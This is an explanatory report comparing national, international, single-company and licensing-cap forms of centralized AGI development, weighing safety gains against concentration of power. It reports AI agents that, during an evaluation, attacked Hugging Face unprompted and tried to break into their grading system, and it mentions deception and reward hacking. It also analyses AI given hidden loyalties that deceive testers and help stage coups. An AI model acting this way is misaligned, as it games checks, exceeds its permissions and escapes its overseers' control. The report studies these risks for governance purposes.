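# Comparing National, International and Single-Company Forms of Centralized AGI Development

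## The four forms and what to compare

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all economically useful cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Several companies are trying to build it, and most of the leading ones are American. Centralized AGI development is any arrangement under which only one organisation, or a small fixed number, is allowed or able to build the most capable AI. Competitors can be kept out by law or by a lead too long for them to close. Proposals and forecasts describe four main forms: a US government project, a consortium of governments, a single private company far ahead of its rivals, and licences that limit the number of developers.

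Definitions of AGI differ, and a proposal that depends on one should state it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas, whether or not anyone would pay for the work. A government that promised to end its monopoly once it reached AGI could keep that monopoly longer under this definition than under one limited to work people would pay for.

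### The four forms

In a US government project, the executive branch directly controls the work. The President, through some agency, decides what the project trains and who uses it, whether the state owns the laboratories or private companies keep their shares and work to government orders. Other American developers lose the right or the means to compete. Hastings-Woodhouse describes how that could happen without nationalization. The Defense Production Act lets the executive compel companies to accept defence contracts, and lets it control the distribution of materials those contracts need. A President might use it to claim so much computing hardware that nobody outside the project could train a frontier model, though she notes that people dispute whether this is feasible, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. The usual precedent is the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme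 that built the atomic bomb. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called in 2024 for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued the same year in *Situational Awareness* that the government would and should take charge.

A consortium is an organisation that several states jointly own and govern to develop AGI. Its members need not have equal control. In Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), William MacAskill proposes a project modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that set up the first global satellite communications network. The United States would run the project day to day, and partner states would have real influence over a few decisions. Consortium proposals generally require all frontier AI development to take place inside the project, so member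 governments would have to shut down or absorb their own companies' efforts. They could not do the same to the efforts of an excluded power, a major state with no share in the project, such as China.

A single private company could reach the same position without any law. Its shareholders would own it, its board and chief executive would control it, and everyone else would be free to compete but unable to catch up. In the usual account, the leading company's models help build better models, which speed up the next round of research, and a lead of months grows until no combination of rivals could resist the company. Few people recommend this outcome. The philosopher Nick Bostrom comes nearest to defending private development. His *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) argues for companies that operate under rules set by a government and whose shares investors around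 the world could buy.

A licensing cap limits the number of developers licensed to train frontier models. The licensed companies stay privately owned and their managers run them within the terms of the licence, while a regulator stops anyone else from training such models. An ordinary licence, such as a pilot's, goes to every applicant who meets the standard, but a cap turns away some qualified applicants, which is why it counts as centralization and plain safety licensing does not. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute go further and favour an international halt to frontier development, in effect a cap of zero.

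In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson judge a single Western project "probably net bad" because of the power it would concentrate. They have considerable doubt about this and warn readers against confidence in either direction.

### Placing a real proposal

Actual proposals rarely match one form exactly. A government project may consist almost entirely of one company's staff working under contract, and a licensing cap with a single holder leaves one private company without competitors. Hadshar and Davidson describe other mixtures. In one, a central project does only pre-training (the first and most expensive stage of building a model) and safety testing, then gives several private companies access to models nearly as capable as its best, which they adapt and sell. In another, many developers remain, but each needs a central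 body's approval before it trains a significantly more capable model.

Three questions place any of these, whatever name its sponsors give it.

- Who owns it? Look for whoever holds title to the model weights and the computers, and whoever collects the profit. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model; whoever copies them has the model.
- Who can command it? Look for the person or body whose orders settle what the project trains, who may use the result, and who runs the place. The power to dismiss the head of the project is usually the most telling sign.
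- Who may compete? Find out what holds others back: a statute, a shortage of chips that the government controls, or nothing except the leader's head start.

A project's owners may not be the people who command it, and when they differ, knowing who commands it is usually more useful for judging who could misuse it. In the Defense Production Act scenario, shareholders would still own the companies, so nothing would formally have been nationalized. But the President would command the work and nobody else could get the chips, which makes it a government project. Similarly, a consortium whose partners vote on everything except how the AI is used has several owners but only one commander on the question that matters most.

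### Safety gained and control concentrated

The main reason to want fewer developers is to lower misalignment risk, the chance that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend, which in the worst case could lead to humans losing control. Developers can't specify every behaviour in advance when they train these systems, and nobody yet knows how hard it will be to make very capable ones reliable. Hastings-Woodhouse cites the AI company Anthropic's view that the difficulty could lie anywhere between very easy and impossible. She suggests looking for clues in present failures, including deception and reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task.

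The number of developers affects how much time the front-runner has for safety work. A lead is the time a rival would need to reach the front-runner's present capability. A developer with a year's lead can spend some of it on testing and repair, or pause for a few months at the dangerous point. A developer with a competitor two weeks behind loses ground with each week of caution, and the caution may achieve nothing if the competitor then releases an equally dangerous system. Centralization would remove some of those competitors. It would also leave fewer organisations holding weights that a thief could copy. Theft can wipe out a lead overnight and hand a dangerous model to people with no interest in restraining it. Hastings-Woodhouse reports a finding by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, that companies may be unable to stop well-resourced states from stealing weights without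 government help.

Centralizing AGI development risks concentrating power, with a small group gaining control over others that courts, voters, rivals or staff can no longer check. Hadshar and Davidson argue that a single project would have more resources than any one of several competitors, and that no outsiders would have both the skill and the motive to expose its misconduct. It would also have less reason to sell its best systems widely and cheaply, leaving everyone else with weaker AI to protect their own interests. And it would grow closer to the government, because it would not have to share the President's attention with other projects. At the extreme, they fear a coup aided by AI systems secretly trained to be loyal to one person. MacAskill's series raises the possibility that, if AI progress accelerates sharply enough, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world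 government.

The arguments for these mechanisms rest on incentives, and there is no direct precedent to test them on. They still show why safety and control are hard to separate. Shutting down a rival gives the remaining developer time to be careful, but it also removes one of the few organisations able to notice the developer abusing its position. Staff who refuse orders are another check, but AGI weakens this check under any form because it can do their work.

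### The baseline at the end of 2026

Both quantities are differences from a baseline, which is what would happen without the proposal. In that case, several private developers would compete under some regulation.

At the end of 2026 the leading US companies are close together, though how close depends on the measure. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days in November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a tutorial site's round-up of company announcements. Parekh (2026), in the commentator's newsletter *AI*, reports that the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI are level on an index that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many tests. On a rival index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, Anthropic leads with 65 points, the best Chinese model has 47, and OpenAI, Google and Meta fall in between, according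 to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Both indices cover only public models, so outsiders cannot tell which company is really ahead. Parekh also describes an unreleased OpenAI model that does better on the company's own measure than any model it sells.

Chinese developers are some months behind American ones. Epoch AI found an average gap of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14, in data that seem to stop around the end of 2025. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives six and a half months for late 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that the gap may be widening to nine months, as Washington restricts Chinese access to rented chips and American companies make their models harder to imitate, but that figure is a projection. All these figures measure how long ago American models reached the current Chinese level. They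 equal the lead only if Chinese developers keep advancing at the pace the Americans did. Many Chinese developers also publish their weights. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates that the best such model, GLM-5.3, matches the hacking skill of the closed frontier six to seven months earlier. Under the baseline, then, guarding the newest weights provides months of exclusivity.

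Regulation in the United States is thin. Six companies signed a voluntary White House accord in September 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They promised internal controls, a team to check the controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. The government appoints no common auditor and prescribes no testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). A few states have passed laws. California enacted one in 2025 that requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and Connecticut passed a broad AI law in 2026 over the objections of a technology trade group (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*). A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would cover developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its Democratic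 co-author is rewriting it, and Democrats won both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so the rules could be tighter in 2027.

### Why the baseline and not an ideal

That last point matters because the baseline is a forecast. Comparing a proposal with the current industry gives the wrong answer if regulation is about to change or the industry is about to concentrate by itself.

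Suppose, for illustration, that misalignment risk would be 20% in an unregulated race, 12% with several developers under the regulation that would probably come, and 10% in a government project. An advocate who compares the project with the unregulated race concludes that it cuts risk by ten percentage points, though the reduction from the likely alternative is only two. A critic who compares it with a perfectly safe world counts the remaining 10% against it and rejects a project that would have helped. The same errors can occur with power concentration. If two companies would otherwise dominate, replacing them with one project adds less concentration than it would in an industry of ten companies. A critic who compares the project with power spread evenly across the population will overstate the harm.

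Hadshar and Davidson doubt the claim, sometimes made by advocates of centralization, that the baseline is itself a single project. These advocates argue that training costs will squeeze out all but one company or that governments will insist on a single project, which would leave only the question of which one to have. Hadshar and Davidson reply that as long as AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, a second developer can split the market and still cover its costs. They add that governments can get involved through contracts and partnerships without merging all the developers. Their argument makes an inevitable monopoly less likely but doesn't rule it out, so a careful assessment would put some probability on a baseline that has already centralized.

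A comparison between one project and several should also assume the same government in both cases. Hadshar and Davidson think the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement is larger than the difference between the two arrangements. They add that good versions of both are probably possible under the same conditions, since each needs a competent US government, either to manage the project or to regulate the companies. A proposal that assumes competent officials in the project and incompetent ones at the regulator therefore favors the single project from the start.

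### The order of the steps

The comparison starts with how much having fewer developers would improve safety, because if the improvement is close to zero, there is no benefit to weigh against the drawbacks. Next is the number of people who would have to cooperate to misuse the project, which allows power concentration to be compared across designs. The four forms then follow in turn: the US government project, along with signs that private companies have already become one in practice, the consortium, the single private company, and the licensing cap. The reaction of excluded powers comes after the forms because it depends on which one they face, and they could cancel the safety gained by speeding up in response. The last steps are to ask whether the people in control would ever give it up, since a risk that lasts five years and one that lasts indefinitely deserve different weights, and then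 to compare all four forms side by side.

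## Estimating how much safety fewer developers would buy

Fewer developers could lower misalignment risk by reducing racing, lengthening the front-runner's lead, cutting the number of separate decisions to release a dangerous system, and leaving fewer sets of model weights to guard. The estimates in this section come from a formal model, arithmetic on invented numbers, and what happened when AI companies tried to slow down in 2026.

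### Less racing

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first AI. Each of n teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. If the winner chose safety level s, its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the other teams, ranging from 0, where it does not care which team succeeds, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

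The maximum μ determines how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. At μ = 1, the weakest possible team can match the strongest by dropping every precaution while the strongest keeps all of its own.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose every team has chosen the same safety level s, and one of them considers lowering it by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning when a rival would otherwise have won is worth s·e to the team, so the cut gains it s·e·ε/μ. But the team would have won anyway in one case out of n, and in that case it now has a riskier AI, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, at

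s = min(1, μ/(n·e))

and the chance of disaster is 1 − s.

With μ = 1 and an enmity e of 0.5, five teams choose a safety level of 0.4, three choose 0.67, and two choose 1. Merging five teams into two therefore removes all the danger in the model, and merging the last two adds no further safety. Lowering enmity also helps. Five teams with an enmity of 0.25 choose 0.8, which is safer than three teams at the original enmity. For a given μ, the formula depends only on the product of e and the number of teams n, so halving enmity raises safety as much as halving the number of teams.

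These results depend on the teams' ignorance. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1 and e = 0.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 3 | 33% | 63% | 53% |
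| 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Knowing rivals' capabilities makes the race more dangerous because a leader who can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners. When every team knows all the capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity e, up to a maximum of 1. Developers in 2026 are closer to this case than to total ignorance, since anyone can compare their public AI models, though not their unreleased ones. For them, the race model implies that going from five developers to two would cut the risk from 67% to 42%. Halving the enmity among five fully informed teams would cut it almost as much, to 45%.

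Extra teams don't always raise the risk in the model. If μ is large and each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and adding teams makes it less likely that a weak team will win.

The model's most important omission is technical difficulty. In the model, teams can always choose total safety and give it up only to win, so a team without rivals would be perfectly safe. This makes the model a poor guide to the effect of going from two developers to one. If nobody knows how to make AGI reliable, a sole developer could take every known precaution and still fail. The model also leaves out regulators, theft, customers who prefer safer products, and what the winner does with its power. It has only one finish line, and every team has the same enmity towards every other.

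In their paper for Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson give further reasons to expect a smaller gain. Teams inside a single project might compete with one another, and regulation could temper racing between separate companies. Competition can also improve safety, because it gives companies a motive to look for faults in rivals' systems, to publish safety research to appear more responsible, and to build safer products if customers want them and can tell which products are safer.

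AI companies call this a race to the top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), says it works partly through recruitment. He asks new employees who joined because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, which he says then become much more interested in the practice. He is describing his own company's strategy and gives no data. He also admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi says Anthropic's standards are still far too low to justify speeding everyone up.

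### A longer lead

Suppose the front-runner needs 12 more months to build AGI and a foreign rival needs 16. The front-runner can then spend up to four months on testing and repair before the rival catches up. Now suppose the government merges all domestic developers, and their pooled computing power lets them work 1.25 times as fast. The merged project finishes in 9.6 months. If the rival does not react, the lead grows to 6.4 months. If the rival also works 1.25 times as fast, it finishes in 12.8 months and the lead shrinks to 3.2. The merger shortens the lead if the rival speeds up by more than about 18%.

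Even in the good case, the rival still reaches AGI in month 16. The merger adds no time before that date and only moves 2.4 months from before the first AGI to after it. Those months may well be more useful afterwards, since researchers could study the finished system and use it in their work. Hadshar and Davidson think the crucial time to slow down is between human-level AI and AI far beyond human ability. If the rival does react, it reaches AGI 3.2 months earlier, and everyone has less time.

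A speed-up of 1.25 times may also be too high. Hadshar and Davidson expect a merged project to be more bureaucratic, and having fewer projects could reduce innovation. If disorganisation from the merger delayed the project by three months, it would finish in 12.6 months and the lead would fall to 3.4 months, even if the rival did nothing in response. Hadshar and Davidson add that China might try to slow the project down, for example by blockading Taiwan. A project that politicians had justified as a way to beat China might also be harder to pause, however large its lead. They conclude that merging projects could either increase or reduce racing between the United States and China.

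### Fewer decisions to release

If five labs each have an independent 5% chance of releasing a system that causes a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%. With one lab, it would be 5%.

This assumes that the remaining lab is as careful as each of the five was. A sole project has no competitors looking for its mistakes, and if it also keeps outside researchers away, it could easily be less careful. If its chance of a disastrous release were 20%, most of the benefit would disappear. The numbers are invented, but in this example the merger would increase the risk only if the sole project's chance were above 22.6%, more than four times that of an ordinary lab.

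The threshold is lower if the labs' mistakes are linked, which seems likely because they use similar methods. Suppose four of each lab's five percentage points come from a flaw that all of them share. The five labs together then have a risk of about 9%, and a sole project would increase the total risk if it were twice as accident-prone as one of them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives some reason to believe in shared flaws. He describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to and tried to break into the system that was grading them, and he writes that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. The agents did this during an evaluation, so a count of dangerous decisions should include decisions to train and test a system internally as well as decisions to release it.

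### Guarding the weights

A merged project would have fewer security systems that could fail. Hadshar and Davidson also expect it to spend more on security than any one competing company could and to have access to the government's best protection. But it would be a more valuable target, so attackers would try harder, and they might start before its defences were ready. A large enough project could even be easier to get into than several small ones, because some weak points, such as staff and buildings, grow with total size. The government could also protect several companies without merging them, or require them to protect themselves. Hadshar and Davidson think theft would become harder but the motive for it stronger. They expect any net benefit to come mainly from stopping less capable thieves, because China has the resources and the motive to keep trying.

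They give no figure for this. ChinaTalk's December 2026 newsletter article *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* offers an indirect one. It estimates that Chinese developers' lag of six to seven months would grow to 13 or 14 if they could not follow American developers so closely. Much of the difference comes from distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that distillation alone shortens the lag by about 6.5 months. It extrapolates this figure from American companies' much larger computing power and from scarce evidence about how well distillation works.

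If that estimate is roughly right, preventing copying could nearly double the American lead. But copying includes distillation as well as the theft of weights, and companies can work against distillation without merging. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. A merged project could give rivals less to copy by keeping its best models off the market, but separate companies could do much the same by delaying the release of new models for a few months.

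### Hadshar and Davidson's verdict

Hadshar and Davidson conclude that the net safety gain is probably small. They expect centralizing to intensify racing between the United States and China, because China would speed up and try harder to steal weights. They think regulators could control the worst racing between Western companies, and they expect races to the top to offset some of the rest. So they expect a merger to do little to reduce the risk of humans losing control to AI or to improve the chance that the United States develops AGI first. They also think several companies could guard their weights well enough. They therefore judge centralizing to be worse overall, because it would concentrate power. They concede that a single project could include checks and balances, but a government could reverse those policies more easily than it could recreate competitors.

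The paper lists several ways its conclusion could be wrong. Strong security might be possible for one project but not for several. Regulators might fail to slow Western companies, since good rules are hard to write for a new kind of risk. China might lack the chips to speed up, in which case a merger would lengthen the West's lead. Someone might design a single project that reliably shares its AI services and resists coups, though its authors had seen no convincing plan for one. Centralization might also be inevitable.

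They also depend on a low estimate of misalignment risk, below 10%, so even a project that removed the risk completely would gain less than ten percentage points. *How to pace the US frontier*, written in August 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives a worked example in which development at full speed carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. A merger that cut such a risk by a third would lower it by 25 points, and many people would accept some concentration of power in exchange. But in the same example, rules imposed on several competing companies lower the risk to about 40%. A merger should be credited only with any reduction beyond that, so the high estimate favours centralization only if regulation is likely to fail.

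Thezvi gives a reason to think that having fewer developers might improve safety. He supports laws that would make developers assess and report their risks, but he doubts that anyone could write a requirement that a company such as xAI or Meta couldn't easily game. However, the government that would write those laws would also have to run a single project.

### Slowing down without merging in 2026

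In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Center for American Progress reports that OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter, and notes that it did not define how pacing would work. Fortune (2026) identified the main difficulty as verifying that a slowdown is happening and holding every company to the same rules at the same time. Otherwise the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, where all of them might be better off if everyone slowed down, but each loses ground if it slows down alone.

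A single project avoids this problem, since it can slow down on one person's order. Separate companies would need an agreement, and Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent one. In his September essay, Amodei likewise wrote that some forms of coordination are legally challenging and would need government support. He proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments then seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving outside evaluators this access. Amodei thought that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for safety research.

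The pauses that followed were much shorter than that. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models in September to work on safety and security. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the company described a "real competitive cost" and said it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards.

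On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect its weights better and to improve the model's alignment (how well its aims match what its developers intend). In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that the company moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to safety and security work, and that more than 100 others were to follow. Smaller-scale research continued, so the delay will set Anthropic back by somewhat less than six weeks.

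In February 2026, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under its revised written policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Fully informed leaders in the race model behave similarly, taking more care as their lead grows. The November delay goes a little further than the policy requires, since according to Amodei no US company leads by much.

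These cases show that companies in a close race will sometimes give up weeks, and perhaps months. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical article in the newsletter Tech Trenches, quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back its Mythos model from February to June. But nobody outside Anthropic can check the November delay, because the company set both the original date and the new one. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pre-training and would spend the time on later stages of training. Tech Trenches accepts that something was delayed, because Anthropic told investors in October of a delay of more than a month, and a false statement to investors would carry legal risk. Anthropic also kept selling new models, and released two on 9 November.

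Outside evaluators are supposed to solve the verification problem. Thezvi welcomed Anthropic's and OpenAI's commitments to admit them but reports that neither company has given them the full access it promised, partly because companies want to protect their intellectual property. A government project would also have secrets to protect and could refuse outsiders entirely.

Anthropic and OpenAI now want common rules. Amodei asks Congress for a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a much more capable model to help build the next one. Anthropic is testing a 14-day version on itself. OpenAI proposed requiring developers to show adequate safeguards before they pass successive capability thresholds. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-authors write that commercial competition "helps prevent a concentration of power", and they favour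 shared standards over a single winner.

The thresholds would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI has decided to publish its progress on this measure. In the race model, telling rivals about capabilities usually raises the danger. But Armstrong and colleagues recognised that secrecy also makes it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

AI Futures Project sets out stricter options, all of which leave several companies in business:

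- A temporary halt to improvements in frontier models, including models that companies use only internally.
- Minimum shares of computing power, for example 70% for serving outside customers and 25% for safety research that the company must publish.
- A ban on using AI models for AI research until, say, nine months after their training ended.
- A ceiling on the risk each company may run, which independent assessors would estimate.

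Auditors with extensive access would have to enforce most of these. The group prefers the risk ceiling if a government can run it well. It says the ceiling depends on subjective judgements, so an incompetent or malicious government could do more damage with it than with a fixed limit on computing power.

In early December 2026 these were still proposals, and no company's pause had lasted long enough to test whether rivals would use the time to overtake it. A compulsory wait also uses up the lead over foreign rivals, which a successful merger would avoid. Two waits of 60 to 90 days would use up four to six months of it if all work stopped, and less if developers continued with older models. ChinaTalk expects limits on American companies to shrink the lead but not eliminate it, because Chinese developers would have less to copy and are short of the chips they need to advance alone. If that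 is wrong, a merger becomes more attractive, but in the earlier example a merger lengthens the lead only if the rival speeds up by less than about 18%.

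## Counting how many people must cooperate to misuse a project

Hadshar and Davidson oppose a merger mainly because it would concentrate power, so the comparison also needs an estimate of that concentration. Power has no agreed unit, but an assessor can instead use a written proposal to count how many people would have to cooperate to misuse the project's AI. A project whose head can act alone is more dangerous than one whose head needs fifty willing colleagues.

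The smallest sufficient group is the fewest people who can carry out a given misuse together. The blocking group is the fewest whose refusal would stop it. Suppose five people hold digital keys to a project's model weights, and any three keys unlock them. The smallest sufficient group is then three people, and so is the blocking group, because if three refuse, the remaining two keys can't unlock the weights. If a lock needs m of n keys, the smallest sufficient group has m members and the blocking group has n − m + 1. Requiring all five keys would make misuse harder, but any one keyholder could then also block legitimate use.

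### The method

The number of people who must cooperate depends on the misuse, so counting starts with specifying the misuse. Spying on a political opponent with the project's AI might take one employee with access, while taking over a government would take many more people. The count then takes five steps.

1. List what the misuse needs. It usually comes to four things: the model weights (or a running copy without its safety restrictions), enough computing hardware, the authority to put the AI to work where it could do the damage, and silence from the people whose job is to notice.
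2. Write down who holds each of these. Include anyone who can grant themselves access, such as the administrator who sets permissions.
3. Find the smallest group that covers the whole list, and the smallest group whose refusal would leave something missing.
4. Correct for people who answer to the same superior, since that person may be able to pressure or replace them.
5. Correct for AI by striking out any staff whose work AI could do on the superior's instructions.

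Suppose a project has six gatekeepers: two control the weights, one runs the computers, one approves deployments and two monitor how people use the AI. Misusing the project requires all six to cooperate, so any one of them can block it. If each would cooperate with probability 0.3 and they decide independently, the probability that all six cooperate is 0.3⁶, or about 0.0007.

| Arrangement | Chance that all six posts go along |
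|---|---|
| Six people who decide independently | 0.07% |
| The head can replace each refuser once | 1.8% |
| The head can try up to five people in each post | 33% |
| AI that obeys the head holds four of the six posts | 9% |
| Nobody is replaceable, but a crisis sways everyone at once | 5% |

If the head can keep dismissing people without limit, the plan always succeeds eventually. The crisis row assumes that one time in ten an emergency raises each gatekeeper's probability of going along to 0.9, and that the probability is lower at other times, so the average is still 0.3. Gatekeepers who hear the same argument for an exception, or fear the same enemy, tend to go along together, so six of them provide less protection than six people deciding independently.

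Each dismissal, however, creates a witness who knows what the head wanted. With no limit on replacements, the head has to dismiss 14 people on average to fill all six posts. Suppose each of them tells an outside authority with probability r, and one report stops the plan. The head then fills a single post without being reported with probability 0.3 / (1 − 0.7(1 − r)). The chance of filling all six this way is 10% if r is 0.2 and 1% if r is 0.5. If everyone who refuses reports the plan, the chance is 0.07%, the same as when the head cannot replace anyone.

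Both effects appeared in October 1973, when President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead, his deputy also refused, and the third official in line carried out the order. But the refusals were public, and the outcry helped end Nixon's presidency.

### The precedent of nuclear command

The US government has spent decades deciding how many people a nuclear launch should require. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a Federation of American Scientists study, reports that only the President can order one and that he needs nobody's approval. Military leaders must then transmit and carry out the order, the Congressional Research Service says.

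Launching land-based missiles takes at least four launch officers, although people often picture two. Five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 missiles, and the missiles launch if two crews turn their keys. By the formula above, four of the five crews must hold out to stop a launch. Both officers in a crew must turn their keys together, so one officer can hold out for the whole crew, and four officers in four different crews could block the launch. Six officers who made up three complete crews could not, because the other two crews could still launch. A submarine launch reportedly needs four people, and any one of them could prevent it on that submarine.

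None of this does much to restrain the President. The law obliges launch officers to refuse an illegal order, but they don't know why an order has come and presume that it is lawful. Knight-Boyle concludes that only the senior officers at the command centre, and probably the head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, would know enough to judge. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told her that he would stop and ask questions if an order came without an attack or crisis. If missiles were already on their way, the President would have less than ten minutes to decide, and his advisers would have little time to object.

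Two officials tried to add a second person to the US president's decision to launch nuclear weapons. In 1974 the defense secretary, James Schlesinger, alarmed by Nixon's behaviour, told officers to seek approval from him or Henry Kissinger if Nixon ordered a launch. General Mark Milley, then the most senior US military officer, likewise told officers to call him during the last days of President Trump's first term. Neither instruction was binding. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War*, past reforms guarded against rogue commanders and accidents, while current proposals are meant to prevent a president from ordering an unwise first strike.

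An AI project needs two counts of how many people must cooperate to misuse it, one for misuse by staff and another for misuse by the person in charge. A rule that two engineers must approve every copy of the weights protects against a thief on the staff, but offers little protection against a project head who can give both engineers orders.

Nuclear history also shows why the number of separate groups matters as well as their size. In 1959 President Eisenhower approved instructions that let certain commanders respond to a major attack with nuclear weapons if they couldn't reach him in time. One person could still start a launch, but several people now had that power. Later presidents withdrew the authority step by step, and the last of it seems to have gone in the 1990s. If five AI companies each have a chief executive who could misuse the company's systems alone, there are five groups capable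 of misuse, and a merger would leave one. This favours centralization, but how much depends on how well the other four companies would restrain the fifth.

### How AI shrinks the group

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines an extreme form of misuse, the illegal seizure of a government. It considers AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons development and hacking. Its argument rests on reasoning about incentives, hypothetical scenarios and the history of coups. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but few happened in established democracies. The paper treats people's reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders as a crucial check on power and describes three ways AI could weaken it.

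The first is an AI workforce loyal to one leader, meaning that developers have trained it to put that person's instructions first. In one scenario, a company replaces its senior engineers with AI that follows any legal instruction. Some engineers want ethical limits as well, but managers decide that these would slow the work. In another, a president announces that AI throughout the executive branch will put his directives first, with only minimal legal checks. Officials resign in protest, which would once have stopped the work, but here it speeds up their replacement.

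A leader might do all this openly and with some legal justification, which would also weaken the monitors. They could report what is happening, but everyone would already know, and the dispute would be over whether it is allowed.

Someone could also give an AI a hidden loyalty, training it to appear to serve an institution while it advances one person's interests. The people who test, buy and deploy the AI would still have to approve it, but they wouldn't have to be willing to help with the misuse, because they wouldn't know about the loyalty. Researchers have already trained AI systems to deceive users about their intentions, but that deception is basic and easy to discover, and Forethought thinks it would currently be very hard to hide a loyalty in a prominent system. The danger would grow as AI took over AI research, because fewer people would see how developers train each new model, and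 one disloyal generation could help produce the next.

Davidson describes obstacles to misusing a project in an interview with Daniel Filan on the AI safety podcast AXRP (episode 46, 2025). A company would have to deceive its staff, its customers and anyone who invented a better test years later. Armed forces also use many specialised systems, which would be hard to subvert together. He recommends hiding the details of safety tests from the team that shapes a model's behaviour. If that team can't prepare the model for the tests, it would need the testers to cooperate.

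Exclusive access is the third route. If only a few people can use the best AI, they need fewer human experts to help them, and anyone who might resist has weaker tools. Exclusive access also makes the other two routes easier. A head of state could get better advice than any opponent on how to install loyal AI, and a chief executive could give an AI a hidden loyalty that outside auditors lacked the skill to find.

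A single project makes exclusive access more likely, because it leaves no rival developers and little commercial reason to share. Forethought adds that outsiders would know much less than the project about how to hide or detect loyalties in AI systems. The project could audit itself, but if it used its own AI to do so, that AI might have the same hidden loyalty. Several projects of similar ability could use their systems to check one another. With one supplier, a hidden loyalty or security flaw could also affect every AI system used by the government and armed forces.

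### Staff as a check, from the Manhattan Project to an automated lab

The Manhattan Project employed around 130,000 people at its peak in 1944. Any of them could in principle have refused or talked, but most had no idea what they were building, because the Army told workers only what their own tasks required. Even Vice President Harry Truman learned of the project only when he became President in April 1945, as Knight-Boyle recounts. The work continued after the physicist Joseph Rotblat left in late 1944, and he is usually described as the only scientist to quit on grounds of conscience.

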